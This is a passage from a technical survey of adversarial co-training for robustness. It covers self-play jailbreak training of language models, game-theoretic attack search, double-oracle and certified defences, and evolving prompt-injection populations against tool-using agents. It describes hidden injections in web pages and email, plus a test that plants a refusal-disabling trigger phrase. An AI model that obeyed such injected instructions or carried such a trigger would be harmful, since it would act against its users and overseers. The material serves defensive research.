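All four found an improvement, ranging from 17 to 38 percentage points. The first three used different judge models. Liu and colleagues averaged three training runs, while Wen and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues each tested released weights. Differences in how the evaluators prompted the model could also have affected the results. Rates from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and benchmark.

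### How much the changing attacker contributes

Better results after co-training don't prove that the attacker had to keep changing. Liu and colleagues compare self-play with a defender trained alone. With the additional fine-tuning that they use in the final method to preserve conversational quality, the attack success rates were:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, alone | Qwen2.5-7B, self-play | Qwen2.5-14B, alone | Qwen2.5-14B, self-play | Llama-3.1-8B, alone | Llama-3.1-8B, self-play |
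|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 56.6% | 48.9% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 20.2% | 17.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| HarmBench | 15.9% | 16.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| DAN | 21.4% | 22.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play has a clear advantage on WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied its seed requests. Self-play and training the defender alone give similar results on HarmBench and on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts written by users. The defenders trained alone appear to have seen only the plain seed requests. If so, the comparison can't separate the benefit of a changing attacker from the benefit of seeing any rewritten prompts at all. Self-play also used 50% more training examples.

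Paulus and colleagues better isolate the effect of the attacker's learning. They trained one AdvGame defender against an attacker that learned only to write in the correct format, and another against an attacker that also learned to succeed. Attacks succeeded less often against the second defender on WildJailbreak (8.5% versus 16.6%) and DAN (10.3% versus 15.0%), and about as often on HarmBench (4.7% versus 5.1%). This supports co-training, but differences of this size can arise by chance. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, three runs of a similar method, differing only in random seed, had a standard deviation of 5.4 points on WildJailbreak and 5.8 on DAN.

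In MAGIC's own comparison, however, the full method was less robust than two simpler versions. Its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 19.8%, compared with 12.7% both when the attacker stayed frozen after its worked examples and when the defender trained on plain harmful requests with no attacker. But the full method complied with 96.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 91.6% for the frozen attacker and 49.6% for no attacker. In this experiment, a changing attacker helped the defender distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but also raised the attack success rate.

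### When the attacks become less varied

Co-training doesn't always widen the range of attacks. In AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the attacker gradually settled on a few ways of framing requests. Its Microsoft developers tried two remedies that keep the choice of individual words more random, though a prompt's wording can vary without its strategy changing. One remedy increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

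The trained defender reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%. On DAN, it reduced the rate only from 39.3% to 24.0%, while AdvGame reduced it from 36.3% to 10.3%. The Microsoft researchers suggest that the narrow range of attacks may be responsible. That would fit these results, but the two methods also differ in their training requests and learning algorithms, and the two evaluations used different judges. Training the same defender against a more varied attacker would test the explanation, but the researchers leave this for future work.

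A stronger attacker also produced a more robust defender. Replacing a 7B attacker with a 14B one lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%. But the defender also complied with fewer of the benchmark's harmless prompts (88.8%, down from 95.6%), so some of the gain may come from refusing more often in general. On DAN the attack success rate hardly changed (25.7% against 24.0%), which suggests that a more capable attacker doesn't necessarily try different kinds of attack.

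In these runs the two players' rewards fluctuated and then levelled off after about 500 steps. Rewards can level off because the attacker has no better strategy to find, or because it has stopped trying new ones. Even the more varied attacker of Liu and colleagues used only five of the 35 tactics for 99% of its attacks, so its defender had little practice against the other 30.

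## Training methods that search beyond the neighbourhood

### Near-exact attack search

A better attack search during training is the most direct way to reduce the deviation gain. Jin and colleagues analyse an ideal version, gradient descent with a max-oracle. The oracle is a subroutine whose cost the theory ignores. In every round it returns an attack y_t with

f(x_t, y_t) ≥ φ(x_t) − ε,

so the deviation gain never exceeds ε. The defender takes an ordinary gradient step against y_t, and after T rounds the algorithm returns one of its defenders at random.

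The theorem describes a smoothed version of the worst-case loss, because φ can have kinks. In the cosine game, for example, its slope stays near 0.63 in size however close x gets to the best defender. The smoothed function is

φ_s(x) = min over x′ of [φ(x′) + ℓ|x − x′|²],

where ℓ bounds how fast the gradient of f changes. If the gradient of φ_s at x has length g, then φ has a subgradient no longer than g at some point within g/(2ℓ) of x. With the best step size, the expected squared length of this gradient at the returned defender is at most

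4K√(ℓD)/√(T + 1) + 4ℓε.

K is the steepest slope of f, and D is how far φ_s starts above the minimum of φ. Only the first term shrinks with more training. If K, ℓ and D are all 1 and ε is 0.01, the second term is 0.04, which allows a gradient of 0.2 however long training runs. The first term takes about 10,000 rounds to fall to the same size. Reducing both terms enough for a gradient of about 0.02 requires an oracle accurate to 0.0001 and 100 million rounds.

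In the cosine game, local training ended at x = −1, the defender's worst choice. A max-oracle corrects this by returning the attack at −3.34 instead of the one at 2.94, which changes the sign of the slope, so the defender raises x. With a step size of 0.1, x reaches −0.025 after 15 rounds and then alternates between −0.025 and 0.038, where φ is at most about 1.02.

This guarantee is global for the attacker but only local for the defender, so training can still stop at a poor local minimum of φ or at any other stationary point.

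The oracle is hard to implement because, as Meunier and colleagues note, finding the worst attack is usually NP-hard. The exact search that Wong and colleagues ran on small MNIST networks would qualify as an oracle, but it doesn't scale. If PGD is used as the oracle instead, ε is unknown. At the trained pair in the cosine game, ε would be 1.26, and the second term of the bound would allow a gradient of 2.3. No slope of φ in that game exceeds 0.67, so the bound rules nothing out. It also rules nothing out for ReLU networks, because their kinks make ℓ infinite.

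### Attacks that only climb

Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2020), in *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium*, require less of the attacker, which starts from the current attack and may follow any continuous path along which the payoff keeps rising. More exactly, at every point the payoff must rise at a rate above ε or curve upward by more than √(Mε), where M bounds how fast the curvature changes, and it may never fall faster than ε. The curvature condition lets the attacker leave a saddle or a local minimum, where the slope is zero. The greedy maximum is the highest payoff such a path can reach.

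A pair (x*, y*) is an ε-greedy adversarial equilibrium if y* is approximately a local maximum against x*, and x* is approximately a local minimum of the greedy maximum starting from y*. For any defender x,

f(x, y*) ≤ greedy maximum from y* ≤ φ(x),

which places the concept between local and global minimax. The attacker's reply can be long, whereas at a local minimax point it has to shrink with the defender's move. But the attacker can't cross a valley to reach a higher hill.

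A small change in the defender can put the attacker on the other side of a valley in the payoff, which makes the greedy maximum jump. For the payoff cos(x + y)·sin(2x + 2y) − exp(−x²), it jumps by 0.77 where x + y crosses −0.62. The definition therefore caps the greedy maximum at its value at x* and averages the result over small random changes in x.

This complication lets Mangoubi and Vishnoi prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists for every bounded payoff with a bounded M, if both players may choose any real numbers. From any starting point, their algorithm finds one with probability at least 9/10, and the number of evaluations is polynomial in the dimension, 1/ε, M, the bound on the payoff and the inverse of the smoothing width. The PPAD-hardness results don't contradict this, since they concern a different kind of solution and players with bounded choices.

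The algorithm's attack search follows the gradient uphill while the gradient is longer than ε. Otherwise, it steps in the direction of strongest upward curvature, and it stops when that curvature is also small. For a payoff between −1 and 1 with M = 1, every step raises the payoff by at least ε²/8, so the search ends within 16/ε² steps, or 1,600 for ε = 0.1.

This doesn't always protect against a distant attack. One of the paper's examples has equilibria at (0, −2) and (0, 2), with the same defender x = 0 but payoffs of 0.2 and 1.0. An attacker at −2 can't climb to 2 because a valley lies between them, but jumping there would raise the payoff by 0.8, which is the first equilibrium's deviation gain.

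Mangoubi and Vishnoi defend the restriction by noting that real attackers have limited computing power. But such attackers can still start from points other than y*, and an attacker who tries two different starting points falls outside the model. The theorem also doesn't cover pixel budgets or ReLU networks, and text has no continuous paths for an attacker to follow.

### Restarts and stored attacks

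Restarts let a climbing search reach peaks on the other side of a valley. At x = −1 in the cosine game, half of the random starting points lead to the better attack, so ten starts miss it less than 0.1% of the time. But ten starts take ten times as much computation, and the best attack on an image may have a basin too small for random starts to land in.

A developer can also store successful attacks so that training doesn't have to find them again. The defender's progress then depends heavily on how the stored attacks are weighted. Suppose the defender at x = −1 trains on the average of the two attacks at 2.94 and −3.34. Their slopes, 0.59 and −0.67, nearly cancel, averaging −0.04. Even if both attacks readjust after every step, the defender needs about 900 rounds to get as close to 0 as it got in 15 with the max-oracle. Training on the worse of the two attacks instead uses that attack's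 full slope.

### Double-oracle training

The double-oracle algorithm keeps a short list of defenders and a short list of attacks, and calculates the weights by solving a game. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it in 2003 for finite games. Adam, Horčík and colleagues extended it to continuous payoffs on closed and bounded sets in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020).

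1. Solve the game restricted to the two lists by linear programming. The result is a mixture p of defenders and a mixture q of attacks.
2. Among all permitted attacks, find the best one against p. Call its expected payoff u.
3. Among all permitted defenders, find the best one against q. Call its expected payoff l.
4. Stop if u − l is at most ε. Otherwise add the new attack and the new defender to the lists and return to step 1.

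The result is useful because the stopping condition guarantees that the mixture p is within ε of the best. Its expected loss never exceeds u, and no other mixture can guarantee a loss below l. In the cosine game, the rounds start from the pair where local training ended and go as follows.

| Round | Defenders in the mixture | Attacks in the mixture | l | u | u − l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2.94 | 0.39 | 1.65 | 1.26 |
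| 2 | −1 | −3.34 | 0.31 | 1.65 | 1.34 |
| 3 | −1 and 1, equally likely | 2.94 (53%) and −3.34 (47%) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The gap grows in the second round, and Adam and colleagues point out that it need not shrink steadily. They prove that the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds for any ε > 0, but they don't say how many.

The example also shows a drawback of mixtures. Each of the two defenders in the final mixture has a worst-case loss of 1.65 by itself, so the guarantee of 1.00 holds only while the attacker doesn't know which one was drawn. Here the developer could deploy the average, x = 0, instead, because the payoff is linear in x. Averaging the weights of two neural networks is not guaranteed to work in the same way.

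Steps 2 and 3 require global searches, as *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) states for a version with more players. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves for finite games that best responses accurate to within ε lead to an ε-equilibrium, so small errors do limited damage there. But with a local search, ε is unknown. If step 2 in the first round climbs from 2.94, it returns 2.94. Step 3 then returns −1, the measured gap is zero, and the algorithm stops with the worst defender in the game and a deviation gain of 1.26.

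Large applications depart from the theorem in both respects. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) replaces the best responses with policies trained by deep reinforcement learning until they converge or reach a fixed number of gradient steps. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) caps the number of rounds to limit running time. A run that stops at the cap may still have a large gap, and a gap computed from learned responses can be smaller than the true gap.

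### Mixtures of classifiers

For image classifiers, Meunier and colleagues analyse a simpler problem in which the networks stay fixed and training adjusts only their probabilities. The worst-case expected loss is convex in those probabilities, so the defender's side is global too. With N_c classifiers, losses between 0 and B, and an attack search whose effect on every classifier's loss is accurate to within δ, the best mixture found in T rounds is within

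2δ + 2B√N_c/√T

of the optimum on the training set. For four classifiers, B = 1 and T = 10,000, the second term is 0.04. The bound can't repair a weak list, though. In a two-dimensional test by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, mixtures of fixed random classifiers did much worse than methods that also trained the classifiers.

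Meunier and colleagues therefore also propose a heuristic for neural networks. It attacks the current mixture, updates one randomly chosen network on those attacks, and occasionally adjusts the mixture's probabilities. Training a mixture of two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and a mixture of four took about twelve times as long.

Xie and colleagues instead update every network in each round and shift probability towards those with lower loss. Their attacker adds random noise to PGD, so it samples from many strong attacks. They prove that an idealised version, with exact sampling and continuous time, approaches a mixed equilibrium at a rate of about 1/T. The proof starts from a distribution that covers the entire space of weights and keeps the weights themselves almost fixed, so nearly all the progress comes from shifting probability towards good networks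 that are already present. A mixture of four networks covers almost none of that space, so the theorem doesn't explain the experimental results.

Xie and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a pixel budget of 8. One attack maximised cross-entropy and the other a rescaled difference between class scores. The accuracies were:

| Defender | Cross-entropy attack | Score-difference attack | Both attacks combined |
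|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 49.7% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Pinot and colleagues, two networks | 53.3% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Meunier and colleagues, four networks | 50.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Xie and colleagues, two networks | 50.9% | 49.3% | 48.5% |
| Xie and colleagues, four networks | 52.1% | 50.1% | 49.4% |

The mixture of Pinot and colleagues beat a single network by 13 points in its original evaluation. Here it does better only against the attack that uses cross-entropy, as the attacks in its training did, and it does worse than a single network under both attacks. Four networks trained by Xie and colleagues gain only 1.8 points, and each training step takes 3.19 seconds instead of 0.72.

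### Populations of language-model attackers

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) brought the double-oracle idea to language models. Its method grows a population of attackers and a population of defenders, and solves a matrix game between them. The equilibrium accounts only for models already in the two populations, so finding a better attacker outside them depends on the training run that searches for one.

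Work from 2026 has moved towards agents that use tools. The main threat to these agents is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) evolves a population of injections, varying the attack method, the wording and the number of rounds. The search favours injections that the defender notices late. Each defender update makes part of the population useless and forces the search elsewhere. Changing the attack method is a large jump in prompt space that a small change in an attacker network's weights may never produce.

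In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) keep earlier versions of both players and choose opponents using preset probabilities rather than an equilibrium calculation. The current defender faces old attackers as well as the newest one, and the current attacker faces old defenders. The paper describes ARLAS, a web-agent method from 2025, as keeping only old attackers. After co-training, the stored attackers are run against two stronger models, and the defender learns from the runs in which those models completed the task safely.

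The stored opponents alone made little difference. With a Qwen3.5-9B defender, attack success was 41.3% before training, 28.1% after co-training without a population and 25.8% with one. Learning from the stronger models reduced it to 0.2%. To separate the causes, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues varied the starting model and the attacks used to collect the demonstrations:

| Starting model | Attacks behind the demonstrations | Success of one attacker | Success in any of eight attempts |
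|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| Original | Stored attackers | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Co-trained | Fixed | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| Co-trained | Stored attackers | 0.25% | 5.0% |

The population was thus most valuable as a source of training examples. The last column combines the results of four stored attackers with two attempts each. Even against the best defender, the combined attempts succeed on twenty times as many cases as one attacker does, so a claim of 0.25% understates how vulnerable the defender is.

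The defender did less well against an outside attacker. On AgentLAB, a separate benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, co-training reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to 15.8%, but the demonstrations then reduced it only to 14.1%. The tasks differ, so the gap between 14.1% and 0.25% doesn't measure the deviation gain. But the last stage of training nearly eliminated the successes of related attackers while barely affecting this one, as one would expect if that stage mostly covered attacks the population already used.

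### Certified bounds

All the methods so far search for attacks, so they bound φ only from below. A certificate is an upper bound U(x) ≥ φ(x) that holds for every permitted attack, including those that no search has found. It needs no equilibrium, and it bounds the deviation gain:

φ(x*) − f(x*, y*) ≤ U(x*) − f(x*, y*).

Bound propagation calculates such a bound by passing ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose two pixels, a₁ and a₂, both equal 0.5, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. A small network computes ReLU(a₁ − a₂) and ReLU(a₂ − a₁), and its margin for the correct class is 1 minus twice their sum. The difference a₁ − a₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 0.2, and the margin is at least 1 − 2 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Because this bound is positive, no allowed attack can cause an error.

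The true minimum is 0.6, because the two units can't both be active, but the range calculation ignores this constraint. With a budget of 0.15, the calculation gives a margin of −0.2 and certifies nothing, although the true minimum is still 0.4. These errors build up over many layers, so developers usually have to train a network specifically to keep its bounds tight.

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if a class wins with probability p > ½, no change of Euclidean length below

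R = σ·z(p)

can alter the answer, where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Moving the input by r shifts the whole cloud of noise by r, which can reduce the winning class's z-value by at most r/σ. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, z(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

A corner of the CIFAR10 pixel budget is 1.74 away from the image. Certifying that distance with σ = 0.25 would require the chance of a wrong answer under noise to be below about two in a trillion. Sampling can't establish this, because even if 100,000 noisy copies all give the right answer, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is only 0.95. More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The certificate also applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original network, so every prediction requires many runs.

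Certificates for text exist only for narrow kinds of change. In 2019, Jia and colleagues used bound propagation to certify small text classifiers against word substitutions. If ten words in a sentence each have five allowed versions, one calculation covers all 9.8 million combinations, but it doesn't cover reordered sentences or unlisted words.

In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, which provides a certificate for harmful prompts. A safety filter examines the prompt and every version with up to d tokens removed from the end, and rejects the prompt if it flags any of them. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a request that the filter would have caught, one of these versions is the original request, so the filter still catches it. This takes d + 1 checks. If the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, the number of checks grows quickly. A 100-token prompt with up to three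 inserted tokens requires 166,751. More checks also mean more false alarms on harmless prompts, and the guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases of the request.

Certifying a chat model's replies is difficult even for one prompt. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) examines whether a given prompt has any harmful reply with at least a chosen probability. If the model samples from ten candidates for each token, there are 10ⁿ possible replies of n tokens. A certificate over prompts would have to rule out harmful replies that likely for every prompt at once. None of these methods covers the kind of attacker that self-play trains against, which can rewrite a request freely.

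### Testing a frozen defender

Without a certificate, a developer can still estimate the deviation gain from below. The test keeps the finished defender fixed and trains new attackers y₁, …, y_k against it:

max over k of f(x*, y_k) − f(x*, y*) ≤ φ(x*) − f(x*, y*).

Both payoffs on the left must use the same requests, judge and sampling settings, or the difference between them may come from the evaluation. Freezing the defender makes the attacker's task easier than in co-training, because a weakness doesn't disappear while the attacker is learning to exploit it.

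The new attackers should start from different places. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues froze their final defender and continued training an attacker, whose success rate peaked at 0.59%. But this attacker started from a checkpoint of the original co-training run, so it may have missed the same attacks as before. That would be like climbing again from 2.94 in the cosine game. A more informative test would add attackers built on other base models, gradient-based token searches and attacks written by people.

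*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) comes closer to giving the attacker a fresh start. It trains a small Qwen2.5-1.5B attacker for each target model and compares defended versions with the undefended one. This comparison is useful because an attacker that can't break even the undefended model is a poor test of the defence. Each attacker receives four examples from a pool of 16 handwritten injections and, after its first attempt on a case, its best attempt so far. Because all the attackers share the same pool, their starting points are still rather alike.

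Chance can make the lower bound too high. Suppose 20 attackers each have a true success rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 100 requests. The standard error of each measured rate is 3 percentage points, so the highest of the 20 will be around 15 or 16%. The developer should therefore choose the best attacker on one set of trials and measure its success rate on a new set.

If an attacker fails on all 1,187 independent cases, the number used in the main test by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, its true success rate on such cases is below about 0.25% with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to that attacker. To learn whether the search could have found a rare weakness, a developer can plant one, such as a phrase that switches off refusals, in a copy of the defender and count how many of the new attackers find it.
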